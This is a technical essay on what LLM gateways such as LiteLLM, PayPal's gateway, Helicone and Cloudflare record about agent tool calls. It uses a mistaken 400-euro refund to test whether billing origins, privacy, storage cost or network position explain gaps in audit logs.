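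OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* follows a tool call about the weather in Paris through the same steps as the refund. With content capture off, the first model request has 47 input tokens, 17 output tokens and a finish reason of "tool_calls". The tool's span contains the name get_weather and an identifier, but neither the city nor the weather. The second request has 97 input tokens and finishes normally. With content capture on, the city and the weather appear in the messages of the model requests. The tool's span in the example still has no arguments or result, which have their own fields.

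A finish reason takes almost no storage space and exposes no customer data. If LiteLLM's two rows had included one, the investigator would not have had to infer from 60 unexplained tokens that the first response ended in a tool call.

The standard is still changing. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, reports that version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and 1.40 added cache token counts. So the standard's developers added details of what tools did before they added the counts that accurate billing requires. The document marks its conventions for generative AI as "Development" rather than stable, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a new repository for them, so the field names may have changed since April.

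### The refund with every field filled in

Suppose the company uses these conventions everywhere and has turned on all the opt-in fields. The refund would then produce three spans.

| Field | First model request | Running the tool | Second model request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | chat | execute_tool | chat |
| Time | 14:03:08 to 14:03:11 | 14:03:11 to 14:03:12 | 14:03:13 to 14:03:15 |
| Input tokens | 12,000 | | 12,180 |
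| Output tokens | 120 | | 90 |
| Finish reason | tool_calls | | stop |
| Tool's name | | issue_refund | |
| Tool-call identifier | | call_81 | |
| Arguments | | Order 58231, 400.00 EUR | |
| Result | | Accepted, reference R-7719 | |
| Input messages | The conversation, with a complaint about order 58213 | | The same conversation, plus the tool call and its result |
| Output messages | The tool call | | A sentence confirming the refund |

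The investigator can now find the mistake in a minute. The complaint is about order 58213, but the tool call requested a refund for order 58231, and the payment system accepted it. If an earlier step had looked up the order, the input messages would probably show whether that step returned the wrong number or the model swapped the digits.

A gateway that handles only model requests can produce only the first and third columns. The middle one has to come from the agent's software, which ran the tool. OpenTelemetry notes that application code often runs tools directly, and encourages developers to add the spans by hand where automatic instrumentation misses them. How the three spans are connected also depends on how the developers wrote the application. A company could therefore install a gateway that follows every convention and still have no span for the refund.

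The recorded text may also differ from what the model received. OpenTelemetry lets a company run its own code on messages before recording them, for example to remove personal details, and software can also shorten them. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span, but it has not yet defined a common format for that reference. An auditor would have to learn each company's method before opening the text.

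### What only the payment system can record

Better logging at the gateway would let the investigator answer some questions but not others. The table compares a gateway that stores only usage, one that also stores text, one that carries the MCP call, and the payment system's log.

| Question | Usage only | With text | With the MCP call | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which refund did the model request? | No | Yes | Only if it also stores text | No |
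| Which refund did the agent's software request? | No | Only as the software reports it | Yes | Yes, if nothing in between changed it |
| What did the payment system reply? | No | Only if a later request reports it | The MCP server's version, if the gateway stores results | Yes |
| Did the money leave the account? | No | No | No | Yes |

Several of the improvements would take little work. The gateway could store the finish reason and the name of each requested tool for every response. It could require a session identifier, so that the two model requests appear as one task. A company worried about storing whole conversations could keep only the arguments of tools that move money, since the gateway already receives the complete tool call. With these changes, the log would show that an agent had asked for a 400-euro refund on order 58231, without storing the rest of the 12,000-token conversation.

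The last row of the table doesn't depend on how much the gateway stores. At 14:03:12, the payment system replied that it had accepted the refund. The transfer might not go through until the next day, or the bank might reject it because the customer had closed the account. Neither event triggers a model request, so no version of the gateway's log would include it. The same is true if an employee notices the mistake a week later and reverses the refund.

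The gateway's text log can also miss repeated payments. If the payment system's first reply never arrives, the agent's software may retry without consulting the model. The customer could then receive 800 euros after a single tool call for 400. The log would contain one refund request and one report that it had succeeded, both accurate. Only the payment system would have a record of both transfers, and perhaps the agent's software, if it logs its retries.

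But the payment system's log is also incomplete. It would show that the support team's software had requested a 400-euro refund for order 58231, but not that the customer had complained about a different order. To explain the mistake, the investigator has to match the payment to the right model request, and timestamps are a poor way to do this when three agents share a server. The match is more reliable if the agent's software sends the tool-call identifier, call_81, with the refund request and the payment system stores it with the reference number. The software already has to return this identifier to the model with the result, to show which call the result belongs to.

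Even this link can break if a gateway rewrites identifiers. Google's Gemini models attach a signature to each tool call, which must be returned on the next turn, but some agent programs drop fields they don't recognise. PayPal's gateway therefore encodes the signature into the tool call's identifier before passing the call to the application, and restores the original identifier on the next request. The payment system would then store the longer identifier while the provider's records have the original, and an investigator would need PayPal's encoding to match them.

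## How gateway records are lost, merged and deleted

A running total of spending can be slightly wrong and still be useful. If a support team spends $2,000 a month and the gateway loses the record of a refund's five-cent tool call, the monthly total is off by 0.0025%. But an investigator who needs that request can't reconstruct it from the other 40,000. She needs every event, in order and unaltered, and the records must be kept until someone asks for them.

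### How much loss each use can tolerate

Network engineers worked on this problem long before language models. *Introduction to Accounting Management* (RFC 2975; Aboba, Arkko and Harrington, 2000) discusses services such as dial-up internet access, where a device measures each customer's use and sends the figures to a billing system. It gives different reliability requirements for different uses of the same data.

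| Use of the data | How much loss it can tolerate |
|---|---|
| Forecasting capacity | A moderate amount, or a lot if the losses don't bias the sample |
| Billing a flat fee | In theory, all of it |
| Billing by usage | As little as possible |
| Dividing costs between departments | As little as possible |
| Auditing | As little as possible, and no more than the accounts under audit |

For the last three, Aboba and colleagues recommend archival accounting, in which the system tries to collect every entry, reconstructs missing ones where it can, and keeps the data for a required period.

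So billing and auditing are in the same class here, which makes them harder to contrast. A phone company that loses the record of a call may be unable to charge for it. But most companies that run an LLM gateway don't use its log to bill anyone outside the company. The provider counts the tokens itself and sends an invoice regardless of what the gateway recorded. The company uses the gateway's figures to divide that invoice and enforce budgets. Aboba and colleagues want reliable data for dividing costs too, because money moves between departments. They also point out that the total is usually known in advance. If a gateway lost one row in a hundred at random from every team, each team's share of the invoice would hardly change.

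Totals are also easier to repair than events. Aboba and colleagues advise that devices report a running total instead of the latest change, because one successful report then makes up for any missing earlier ones, although it doesn't recover the individual events that were lost.

Their view of merging also fits billing better than auditing. They write that a system can always combine interim reports from one session without losing information, but needs separate records if the price changes partway through. "Information" here means whatever affects the bill. By that standard, a gateway could combine a request about order 58213 with one about order 58231 if both cost the same per token.

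### From memory to the database

LiteLLM holds finished requests in the gateway's memory and writes them to its database in batches. LiteLLM's *Best Practices for Production*, a 2024 copy of its documentation, gives a default interval of ten seconds but recommends 60 seconds for production. The current guide, *Production Best Practices*, also recommends 60, because writing each request separately would put too much load on the database. Speed was another reason to keep these writes out of the main program, since moving them to a separate server improved the median response time by 70% in LiteLLM's tests.

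The second of the refund's two model requests finished at 14:03:15. If the next batch is due at 14:04:00 and the gateway process dies at 14:03:40, the customer still has the 400 euros, but both rows disappear and the totals in the database end up about ten cents too low.

LiteLLM's *Incident Report* describes brief database outages during which the gateway froze while trying to reconnect. Kubernetes, the software that supervises the gateway processes, killed them when they didn't answer its health checks. A process killed this way can't save what it holds in memory, so any rows waiting to be written to the database would presumably have been lost.

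The running totals have their own queue in memory, which holds 1,000 updates by default. According to LiteLLM's *Spend Update Queue Full Warnings*, the gateway starts merging updates when the queue reaches 800. For example, 800 charges of five cents to the same key would become one charge of $40. This doesn't harm an investigation, because the gateway writes rows to the request log separately. yuneng-jiang (2026), in *Spend Update Queue Aggregation Never Triggers with Default Presets*, found that merging never started under the default settings because the threshold was 2,000 updates and the queue could hold only 1,000. Once the queue was full, new updates had to wait. The developers fixed this in February 2026.

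When ten or more copies of the gateway update the same totals, they can block each other in the database. LiteLLM's *High Availability Setup (Resolve DB Deadlocks)* recommends sending the updates to Redis, a shared in-memory store, instead. One copy at a time then collects the updates, merges them and writes them to the database. The updates in Redis survive if a single gateway process crashes. But LiteLLM's *Redis Sizing* warns that Redis can discard queued spend updates when it runs short of memory. It also advises administrators to have Redis save its contents and to test whether the queue survives a failure.

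Aboba and colleagues recommend storage that survives a restart. They suggest that it may even matter more for reliable accounting than a network connection.

If the database is down, LiteLLM's writes to the request log fail or wait until the database is back. By default, the gateway also stops accepting keys that it hasn't checked recently. An administrator can let requests with those keys through under a restricted fallback identity. LiteLLM recommends this only for gateways that nobody can reach from the public internet. An agent could then keep requesting refunds during the outage while the gateway could neither confirm whose key it was using nor log its requests.

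### PayPal's four silent losses

PayPal's first usage pipeline also relied on a queue in memory. The control service put an event in the queue for each request, and another process sent it on. Sasidharan and colleagues report that the pipeline lost events, without any error, in four situations:

- The queue was full.
- The service had used up its attempts to send the event.
- A copy of the service was shutting down.
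- The application disconnected before the end of the answer, so the token counts never arrived.

Events were more likely to be lost at the busiest times, when queues fill up, and during long answers, when applications are more likely to disconnect. These losses could therefore have distorted even a forecast, which can tolerate a good deal of random loss.

PayPal's engineers moved the record to the access log of Envoy, the proxy that carries the traffic. Envoy writes an entry for every stream, including any that breaks off, is rejected immediately, or arrives while the control service is down. The control service supplies the caller and the price from data it holds in memory, and the filter supplies the token counts.

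1. Envoy writes it as one line of text, which goes to the machine's disk.
2. A logging program on the machine sends it to a central log service.
3. The log service passes it to PayPal's data warehouse.
4. A query in the warehouse removes duplicates whenever somebody reads the data.

Log entries can still be lost in two known ways. If Envoy crashes, it can lose at most a few seconds of entries that it hasn't yet written. If the whole machine fails, a few more seconds of entries that the logging program hasn't yet sent can also be lost. PayPal says only that it handles millions of requests a day. At five million, the average would be 58 a second, so losing five seconds of entries across the entire gateway would remove the records of about 290 requests, or 0.006% of the day's total. Fewer would be lost if only one of several proxies crashed.

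Envoy also writes interim entries every few seconds while a long answer is in progress. These identify the caller but don't contain the token counts, which come at the end. If the proxy crashes before then, PayPal may know who sent the request but not what it cost. When usage records are incomplete, they usually show the cost but not the caller.

The new design also lost data silently, because Envoy discards information from an outside service unless the administrator has approved that type of information in advance. Until PayPal's engineers approved the control service's information, the columns that depended on it were empty. The engineers found the problem only when they tested with a real copy of Envoy. During the move, they also ran the old and new pipelines side by side to compare the results.

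### When something breaks, does the request go through?

PayPal's gateway lets observability fail open, so requests continue without the metrics service. Access control fails closed, meaning the gateway refuses requests if the control service breaks or can't evaluate an access rule. Sasidharan and colleagues argue that an access rule isn't really a rule if it stops applying during an outage.

| Event | What happens to the request | What PayPal's usage record is likely to contain |
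|---|---|---|
| The metrics service is down | It continues | The normal entry |
| The control service is down | The gateway refuses it | A refusal, probably without the caller's name |
| The caller has no budget left | The gateway refuses it | The caller and the refusal |
| The application disconnects early | It ends early | The caller, perhaps without complete token counts |
| Envoy crashes | It ends early | At best an interim entry |

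This rule is sensible for thousands of developers asking for help with code. A company might want the opposite for the few tools that move money, so that an agent can't issue a refund unless a record of it already exists. The gateway or the payment software would then have to wait for an entry to be saved to storage before each such call. LiteLLM batches its writes to avoid that kind of load, but refunds are rare enough that the extra writes would probably be manageable.

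PayPal's record of refused requests is useful for accountability as well as for chargeback. It includes requests that had invalid credentials, asked for forbidden models or went over a limit, along with whatever information the gateway has about the caller. If an agent had tried 30 times to reach a forbidden model, an investigator could see the attempts.

### Duplicates and daily sums

A system that resends data after a failure can deliver the same record twice. PayPal's pipeline allows this and uses the request ID to remove duplicates when somebody reads the data. Envoy generates the ID and ignores any that the client sends, because a client could give two different requests the same ID, and one would then disappear from the report.

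LiteLLM removes duplicates when it writes. Hugging Face's copy of the schema makes the request ID the table's primary key, so two rows can't share one. LiteLLM's *Maximum Retention Period for Spend Logs* says the database ignores a new row that conflicts with an existing one, without reporting an error. This works well for real duplicates, but if two different requests ever had the same ID, LiteLLM would keep only the first. PayPal's method is safer in this respect because the warehouse removes duplicates only from the view and keeps the underlying rows. Companies with very large logs can divide LiteLLM's table by date. The key then combines the request ID with the start time, so requests with the same ID but different start times can both survive.

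The daily spending tables also merge each day's requests into a single row. A row for 40 requests might show 480,000 input tokens and $2.00, which is enough to divide the bill. But it doesn't preserve the sequence of the requests, so an investigator couldn't tell whether an agent looked up a customer's order before or after issuing a refund.

The daily rows can also outlast the detailed ones. LiteLLM has daily tables for users, teams, organisations, tags, end users and agents, but its cleanup job deletes rows only from the tag table, and only if an administrator asks for it. If a company deletes its request log after a week, the team's row for the day of the refund could be the only record left eight months later.

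### Deletion by age and by size

LiteLLM's cleanup job deletes nothing by default, but an administrator can set a maximum age for the request log. LiteLLM's sample configuration sets it to seven days. The stated purpose of deleting old rows is to limit the size of the database and keep it fast. The same age limit applies to the index of tool names, so the index can't be used to look up requests whose rows have been deleted.

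LiteLLM also offers a size limit, because a burst of traffic can fill a disk before any row is old enough to delete. In its example, cleanup starts when the log exceeds 180 GB and removes the oldest rows until less than 20 GB remains. LiteLLM estimates 2 KB per row, so 20 GB holds around 10 million rows. A gateway handling five million requests a day, LiteLLM's example of a busy one, would have about two days of history left after cleanup.

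LiteLLM deletes a row as soon as either the age limit or the size limit applies. A company that promises its auditors a year of records but also sets a size limit may end up with far less. One agent stuck in a loop could fill the table with its requests and cause LiteLLM to delete everyone else's.

Storing the text makes this worse. The refund's 12,000-token prompt takes up roughly 48 KB, about 25 times LiteLLM's estimate for a row. If every row were that size, 20 GB without compression would hold only about two hours of the same traffic. The setting that would preserve the order number and the amount could therefore shorten how long LiteLLM keeps them.

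Rows can also stay longer than intended because cleanup falls behind. By default it runs once a day and deletes at most 500,000 rows from each table, so a table that gains five million rows a day keeps growing. LiteLLM says that a backlog of 100 million rows would take months to clear at this rate. An outsider therefore can't tell from a stated 30-day limit how far back the log goes, and customers' data may remain long after the company thinks it has deleted it.

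Administrators can also stop LiteLLM from writing some or all of the rows. The table shows how these settings and the two limits would affect the refund.

| Setting | What it removes | Effect on the refund's two rows |
|---|---|---|
| disable_spend_logs | The whole request log | Neither row exists |
| disable_error_logs | Failed requests | The second row is missing if that request failed |
| disable_pre_routing_error_logs | Requests refused before the gateway chose a destination | The second row is missing if the key had run out of budget |
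| Maximum age of seven days | Older rows | Both rows are gone after about a week |
| Maximum size | The oldest rows | Both rows last until traffic pushes them out |

LiteLLM recommends turning off error logs in production and sending errors to an outside monitoring tool, because a long provider outage would otherwise fill the table. A narrower setting drops requests refused because the key is invalid or expired, the budget is exceeded or the model is forbidden, but still logs provider errors, rate-limit errors and guardrail blocks. PayPal keeps these refused requests to study abuse.

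The row for a refused second request could hold the log's only copy of the payment system's reply if text storage is on. A setting meant to save disk space would remove that copy.

An investigator may be able to tell that rows are missing. According to LiteLLM, a separate table counts successful and failed requests as they enter the gateway, by date and request type. If the table shows 50,000 requests for a day and the log has 46,000 rows, 4,000 requests were never logged or have since been deleted. The counts don't identify the callers.

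### What the audit logs cover

LiteLLM does keep detailed records of changes to keys, teams, users and models, in an audit log called LiteLLM_AuditLog. LiteLLM's *Audit Logs* gives the example of an administrator who raises a team's budget from 0 to 2,000. The comparison below shows that entry next to the default record of the refund.

| Question | The budget change | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | An update to a team | A chat request |
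| Who did it? | A named user, with the hash of the key | The hash of a shared key, and the team |
| What did it affect? | The team's ID | Missing |
| What changed? | The budget, from 0 to 2,000 | Missing |

The budget entry comes close to an accountability record, but before LiteLLM version 1.84.0, anyone changing a budget could put another person's name on the change by adding a header to the request. LiteLLM now ignores the header unless an administrator has allowed it for that key or team.

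In March 2026, companies could send LiteLLM's spend logs to outside storage and security tools, but not its audit logs (yuneng-jiang, 2026, *Add Audit Log Export to External Callbacks*). They can now export both, and can keep the audit logs in separate storage with stricter access and longer retention. LiteLLM's cleanup job doesn't delete the audit records in the database.

LiteLLM's list of audited changes doesn't include the gateway's general settings. If an administrator excludes the support team from text storage, that changes a team and should produce an audit entry. Turning off the whole request log changes a general setting, so it may not produce an entry, even though an investigator would want to know about it more.

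PayPal's equivalent is an activity record that its engineers can add to but not edit. It covers every change administrators make to models, prices and policies through the gateway's management interface. The system writes each policy change and its entry in the activity record in the same database transaction, so the database saves either both or neither, and a crash can't leave a new spending limit in force without a record of who set it.

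PayPal's usage record can't have the same guarantee, because the provider has already run the model on its own computers by the time Envoy writes its entry, and no database can undo that. A company could save an entry before the call and complete it afterwards. An incomplete entry would then at least show that something had started. The payment system is better placed than the gateway to record the refund, because it can save the payment and the record together.

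Some other gateways use the word "audit" in the same way. Postman's *Review gateway audit logs* describes a record of every configuration change and administrative action, with token usage shown beside it. According to DeltaLLM's *Audit Logs*, that gateway's audit log can also include individual requests if the administrator turns this on, and retention and redaction settings determine how much of their content a reader can see.

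### Telephone records as a counterexample

Records made for billing can be good evidence. Telephone companies created call detail records to charge for calls, and police and courts have relied on them for decades to show who contacted whom. A typical record holds the calling number, the number called, the start time and the length of the call. Aboba and colleagues mention that before networks carried this data, companies stored it on paper, film or magnetic media and physically moved it to a central office for billing.

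Telephone billing records work as evidence mainly because the company charged for the same event that investigators cared about, a call between two numbers. Each chargeable call produced its own record. The company had reason to keep these records accurate, because a missing one lost it money and a customer who found an unfamiliar call on an itemised bill would complain. In the United States, federal rules long required carriers to keep billing details of toll calls, including the caller's name, for 18 months, even if the customer had already paid.

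In the case that became *Carpenter v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2018, an FBI agent used a phone company's location records to place Timothy Carpenter's phone near four robberies. The records didn't show who was holding the phone or what anyone said, and prosecutors relied on his accomplices' testimony for his part in the robberies.

A gateway's usage row resembles a call detail record. It contains a key, a model, a time and a quantity, so it is good evidence that, for example, a support team's software contacted a particular model at 14:03:08. An investigator who only wants to know which models a team used might need nothing else.

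The refund is harder because the model didn't hold the money. The closest telephone equivalent would be a phone company's record of two calls to an adviser, one before and one after a bank transfer that the caller arranged on another company's line. The other company would have the record of that call, and the bank would know whether it had paid.

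## Whether the billing origin explains the gaps

The usage record of the mistaken refund lacks the acting principal, the arguments of the tool call and the outcome. One possible explanation is that gateways were first built to meter usage, so developers left out these fields because billing, quotas and routing didn't require them, and later versions of the logs kept the same format.

The billing explanation combines a claim about how developers first chose the fields with a claim about how those fields were inherited, and either could be true without the other. It also has at least five rivals. The table lists what one would expect to find if each explanation were the main cause.

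| Main cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Billing origin | Gateways that began as prompt loggers lack fewer of these fields than gateways that began as meters |
| Privacy | Developers cite sensitive data when they leave something out, and keep details that aren't sensitive |
| Storage cost | Developers drop bulky fields and keep small ones |
| Position in the network | Every gateway lacks what happens outside it, until the tool call passes through it |
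| Timing | Logs from before tool calls were common lack these fields, and newer ones have them |
| Commerce | Customers can get the missing fields by paying for a higher tier |

Several of these could be true at once, and a cause that fits one gap may not fit another.

### Gateways that logged text from the start

LiteLLM's first request log stored whole conversations, even though its developers attached it to the code for spend totals. LiteLLM also offered an integration with Supabase, a hosted database service, for logging requests and tracking total spending across providers. Its instructions told developers to create a table with columns for the messages and the response, neither of which is needed to add up spending. The instructions probably date from 2023, because their list of providers includes Google's PaLM models. The simplest version of the billing explanation, that developers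 who were tracking spending logged only what they needed to calculate it, is therefore wrong about LiteLLM.

Other gateways began as prompt loggers. Helicone, an open-source proxy, launched in about March 2023, a few months before Databricks announced the MLflow gateway. One of Helicone's founders, posting on Hacker News as justintorre75 (2025), recalled that the first version let teams trace requests and responses, track token usage and debug problems in production. According to PulseAugur's *Helicone.ai launches open-source logging for OpenAI applications*, the original launch post listed prompts, completions, latencies and costs as the data Helicone captured, with rate limits for individual users still to come. The PulseAugur piece is an AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, Helicone logged prompts and completions before it could limit individual users, whereas LiteLLM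 had spend totals before it had a log.

An older copy of Helicone's introduction for developers lists "Logs all of your requests to OpenAI" first among its features, ahead of rate limits and cost tracking. Its sample code names the user as alice@bob.com, labels the request with a conversation number, and sets a quota of 100 requests per user. The database also emphasized logging requests. In October 2025, *remove old tables we moved to clickhouse* (chitalian, 2025) deleted six tables whose data Helicone had moved to a faster database. Two of them were called "request" and "response", and each response pointed to its request. Helicone's current record still has a field for the full body of each.

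Velvet, a later proxy, did little besides logging at first. It forwarded calls to OpenAI and stored the requests and responses in the customer's own PostgreSQL database, where the customer could search them with ordinary queries. Its founders had found existing tools, including Helicone, hard to use, and wrote that they "just wanted a database."

If the support agent had sent its requests through either proxy, the log would have contained the tool call, including order 58231 and the 400 euros. So a gateway's origin seems to affect whether it keeps the arguments. But origin isn't decisive, since LiteLLM also kept them for a week.

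The prompt loggers, Helicone and Velvet, would have done little better on the other two gaps. Helicone logs whatever user name the application sends, as LiteLLM does in its end-user field, and both loggers depended on the agent's software to report the payment system's reply. Neither logger began as a meter, so a billing origin can't explain those gaps in their logs.

### What remains when the text goes

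Cloudflare also stores text by default, and its reason for letting customers leave it out is privacy. Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026) introduced a header that an application can add to a request to keep the prompt and the answer out of the log. Cloudflare recommends it to customers who need usage figures but "do not want to persist sensitive prompt or response data". Cloudflare's documentation likewise gives "privacy or compliance requirements" as the reason to turn logging off altogether. (The headers for individual requests control only the logs that the gateway itself stores, so they don't change what Cloudflare exports to a customer's other systems.)

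Helicone's *Omit Logs* gives similar reasons for a similar option. It mentions the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and HIPAA (the US law on health information), and says customers can still track costs, latency and token usage.

Without the text, Cloudflare's log entry still contains the token counts, model, provider, status code, cost and duration. That is a usage record, although Cloudflare launched its gateway mainly to give developers visibility and stored the text by default. Omitting text for privacy can therefore produce the same log as a billing origin would, so a reader can't tell from the fields alone why the conversations are missing.

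Bifrost, another gateway, has an option that makes the privacy motive easier to separate from storage cost. When a customer has turned off content logging for a request, Bifrost can write a database row without the content and save the complete text in separate file storage. The log page never shows the text, and only someone with direct access to the storage can read it. The company still pays to store all the text but gains control over who can read it.

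LiteLLM has given no reason for its default. Privacy is a fair guess, since LiteLLM masks secret keys in stored text and lets an administrator exclude a single team. But privacy can't explain everything missing from its rows. Those rows can include a user's email and network addresses, which are personal data, but they have no column for the model's finish reason, which reveals nothing about the customer.

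### Seven kilobytes of prices

Saving disk space might have been one reason LiteLLM's developers left out long conversations, but it probably wasn't the main one, because another of their defaults fills space with data that isn't used. LiteLLM maintains a list of every model's prices and other details, and by default it copies the model's entry, about 7 KB, into the metadata column of each row. LiteLLM's table of which features use which stored details has the note "Nothing reads it from stored rows" for this copy.

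The next table compares that copy with the text of the refund, for a gateway that handles five million requests a day. It assumes four bytes per token and no compression.

| Stored with every request | Size | Added per day |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call like the refund's | 0.1 KB | 0.5 GB |
| LiteLLM's copy of the model's entry | 7 KB | 35 GB |
| A prompt as long as the refund's | 48 KB | 240 GB |

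LiteLLM could store about 70 such tool calls in the space taken up by one copy of the price list entry. The copies probably take up less than 35 GB a day, because databases compress repetitive text well. Without compression, LiteLLM's own estimate of 2 KB per row would be too low, unless it is for a deployment where an administrator has excluded the copies.

Storage cost could still reasonably explain why gateways leave out an agent's whole conversation, which can be several times larger than everything else in the row. Ordinary conversations are much shorter. Helicone's founders said it had processed 2.1 billion requests and 2.6 trillion tokens by January 2025, or about 1,240 tokens per request. At four bytes per token, that is about 5 KB of text, less than LiteLLM's copy of the model's entry.

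Helicone's founders write that as volume grew, queries that had taken milliseconds began to take minutes, so they rebuilt the system and split the data among several kinds of storage. Helicone still stores complete requests and responses by default, although the founders could have dropped the text instead of rebuilding.

The 7 KB also counts against part of the billing explanation. If LiteLLM's developers had kept only what a billing job needed, they would have left out the price list entry, because the row already contains the calculated cost. An auditor with direct access to the database might use the entry to check an old charge, but no LiteLLM feature does. The copied entry suggests a less deliberate process, in which developers save whatever data the surrounding code already has, which is often a price when that code grew up around spending.

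### What a gateway is responsible for

Apache APISIX is unusually explicit about what its gateway leaves to other software. The gateway applies its policies to the model traffic that passes through it. The application is responsible for its own authorisation, tool selection, workflow state, agent coordination and judging the quality of the model's answers. With logging turned on, APISIX records the model, latency, token usage and time until the answer began.

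Some of these exclusions follow from the gateway's position in the system. Workflow state is in the application's memory. If the support agent had completed two of five steps when it issued the refund, APISIX could log that only if the application sent it. The employee's permission to give refunds is also stored in another system.

APISIX could log tool selection, however, because the model's choice of issue_refund is in the response that the gateway forwards. Leaving it out is a decision about what the product is for. A list of exclusions like this one is therefore evidence that both the product's purpose and the gateway's position in the system explain the gaps. We can separate the two explanations by looking at a log that was built for a different purpose and recorded at a different point in the system.

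### A log designed for auditing

Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent that investigates faults in a customer's cloud systems and can act to fix them. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) According to Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the agent automatically logs its actions so that the customer can see what it did, when and why. Microsoft intended the log to show details such as which tools the agent used and whether it acted on its own or waited for approval.

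The log has nine event types. The table shows the five that matter most here and what each might contain if a refund agent kept a log of the same design.

| Event | Main content | For the refund |
|---|---|---|
| AgentToolExecution | Start or end of the call, tool name, arguments, result, the agent that made the call, call ID | issue_refund, order 58231, 400 euros, accepted, the refund agent, call_81 |
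| ApprovalDecision | Approval or rejection of a proposed action | Whether somebody had approved the refund |
| AgentHandoff | One agent passing work to another | The order-lookup agent handing over the task |
| IncidentActivitySnapshot | Status, whether the agent resolved the incident or only helped, whether it acted autonomously or under review, times | Whether the complaint was resolved, and how much the agent did alone |
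| ModelGeneration | Agent, model, input and output tokens, conversation | 12,000 tokens in, 120 out |

The other four types cover the agent's replies, the start and end of its sessions, decisions about which agent should handle a task, and commands the agent runs on Azure. Every event includes the agent's name and ID, the time and a trace ID, so an investigator can follow one request from the user's message to the last tool call.

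The agent's log has fields for most of the missing facts about the refund. The agent logs each tool call when it starts and again when it ends, with a shared call ID. If the software crashed during the refund, the log would probably contain a start without an end, so the investigator would know to check with the payment system. The same crash leaves one successful row in LiteLLM's log.

Token counts appear in only one of the nine types, and Microsoft lists no field for price. Consumption tracking is a separate feature.

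The log is less complete about people, because the fields that every event shares identify the agent but not the person it was working for. The approval event may include the approver's name, but Microsoft doesn't list that event's contents, so an administrator would have to check before relying on it. "Resolved by the agent" is also unclear, because Microsoft doesn't explain who or what decides that an incident is over.

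The auditing purpose may not explain all of this, because Azure SRE Agent also differs from a gateway in its position. The software that runs the tools writes the log. The next table separates the two differences.

| | Handles only model traffic | Handles the tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Grew out of counting usage | LiteLLM's default rows: neither arguments nor result | LiteLLM's MCP record: arguments required, result optional |
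| Built for logging or auditing | Helicone and Velvet: arguments in the stored text, result only if a later request includes it | Azure SRE Agent: arguments and result, each in its own field |

Both differences matter. Although LiteLLM grew out of counting usage, its developers made the arguments a required field once the tool call passed through their gateway, but they didn't require the result. The prompt loggers had a reason to keep arguments, but they weren't in a position to record results. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because there are only four examples and the products differ in many other ways.

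### PayPal's fresh start

The claim about inheritance is easiest to test on a company that designed its own record. PayPal's engineers tried an existing proxy before building their own. Sasidharan and colleagues write that the proxy's basic routing worked, but at the time it lacked support for live voice traffic, decisions based on the caller's identity, enforceable budgets for people and departments, and the kind of cloud credentials PayPal wanted. They don't list a record of what agents did with their tools among the missing features.

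It isn't among PayPal's ten design requirements either. The attribution requirement is that every request should produce a lasting, priced usage record that names the user or the registered application. PayPal's engineers met it with a record of the caller, tokens, cost and status, but no tool arguments or results.

A gateway can end up with the usual gaps without taking over another vendor's database table. PayPal's engineers chose their fields for chargeback and usage analysis, which are current needs. PayPal isn't a perfect test, because it gradually replaced an earlier gateway of its own, and some of the old design choices may have carried over. But its engineers rebuilt the usage pipeline and moved the record to a different program, so they had a good opportunity to add tool calls if anyone had wanted them.

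LiteLLM's history is also evidence against the idea that the gaps were simply inherited from billing. Its developers dropped the text after a week, brought it back a year later as an option, and doubled the number of columns. They kept only the table's name and its basic unit, one row per model request. That unit may owe little to billing, since Helicone's old tables used it too, and it is the obvious choice for a proxy that handles one request at a time.

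PayPal does keep detailed audit records of the gateway's own decisions. Besides policy changes, it logs every decision to issue or refuse a platform's token, with a reason code. It also logs events from its data-loss-prevention system, which inspects prompts for personal and payment details in the uses that need it, and can block a request or replace the details before they reach a provider. PayPal's engineers were therefore willing to write audit records for the LLM gateway, but they wrote them for actions the gateway takes, and a separate system controls the tools.

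### Age and price

The age of the early logs explains some of their gaps. Helicone's old sample code used text-davinci-003, which only returned text. OpenAI introduced function calling, the forerunner of today's tool calls, in June 2023, about three months after Helicone launched and two weeks before Databricks announced the MLflow gateway. People designing logs that spring therefore had little reason to include a column for a function's arguments.

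LiteLLM added its request log in January 2024, seven months after tool calls became available, and the first version could store the calls as part of the text. LiteLLM has since added an index of tool names and the record for MCP calls, as one would expect if timing mattered. But age can't explain why PayPal's record has no field for what a tool did, because that record describes a gateway as it operated in September 2026, when the company's engineers were using coding agents every day.

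Vendors might also reserve the most useful records for customers who pay more. LiteLLM does this to some extent, since IP address tracking is a paid feature and its log of configuration changes is on by default only for companies with an enterprise licence. But its paid tier has included billing features too, such as spend-tracking tags, and its instructions for storing text don't mention a licence. Langfuse reports that Cloudflare offers logging on all its plans. Paid tiers may explain why some companies' logs lack IP addresses, but there is little sign that they explain the missing arguments or outcomes.

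### Which explanation fits which gap

The evidence strongly favours the gateway's position as the explanation for the missing outcome. Meters, prompt loggers and PayPal's gateway can all receive the refund's result only in a later request. The same is true of Langfuse's gateway, even though routing did not come first there. Langfuse specialises in tracing and launched the gateway without retries, fallbacks or caching. Position is not a sufficient explanation when the tool call passes through the gateway. LiteLLM's MCP record could include the tool's reply by default, but its developers left that choice to the customer. They may have been concerned about privacy or simply had no use for the reply.

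A gateway can store arguments as part of the conversation or in a separate field, so their absence from the logs needs two explanations. Privacy is the best-supported reason for leaving out the conversation. Cloudflare and Helicone both give that reason, and Bifrost's hidden copies are hard to explain otherwise. Privacy is still only a guess for LiteLLM's default, and saving storage is a plausible second reason where agents send very long prompts.

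Size and privacy are weaker reasons for not logging tool calls in a separate field. A tool call like the refund's takes up 100 bytes, and an order number and an amount are less sensitive than the customer's complaint, although other tools' arguments can be just as private. The first half of the billing explanation accounts for this gap fairly well. PayPal's gateway already reads the names of the tools a model calls, and its engineers use them to save tokens because that was their job. The evidence is moderate, since it comes mainly from one company and concerns what PayPal needs now rather than what gateways were first built to do.

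Billing probably influences how gateways log the acting principal more than it influences any other field. PayPal's gateway writes the same kind of usage record for requests charged to a personal budget and requests made by business applications, but the record identifies a person in the first case and only the application in the second. In both cases, the recorded identity is the one PayPal uses for budgets and access.

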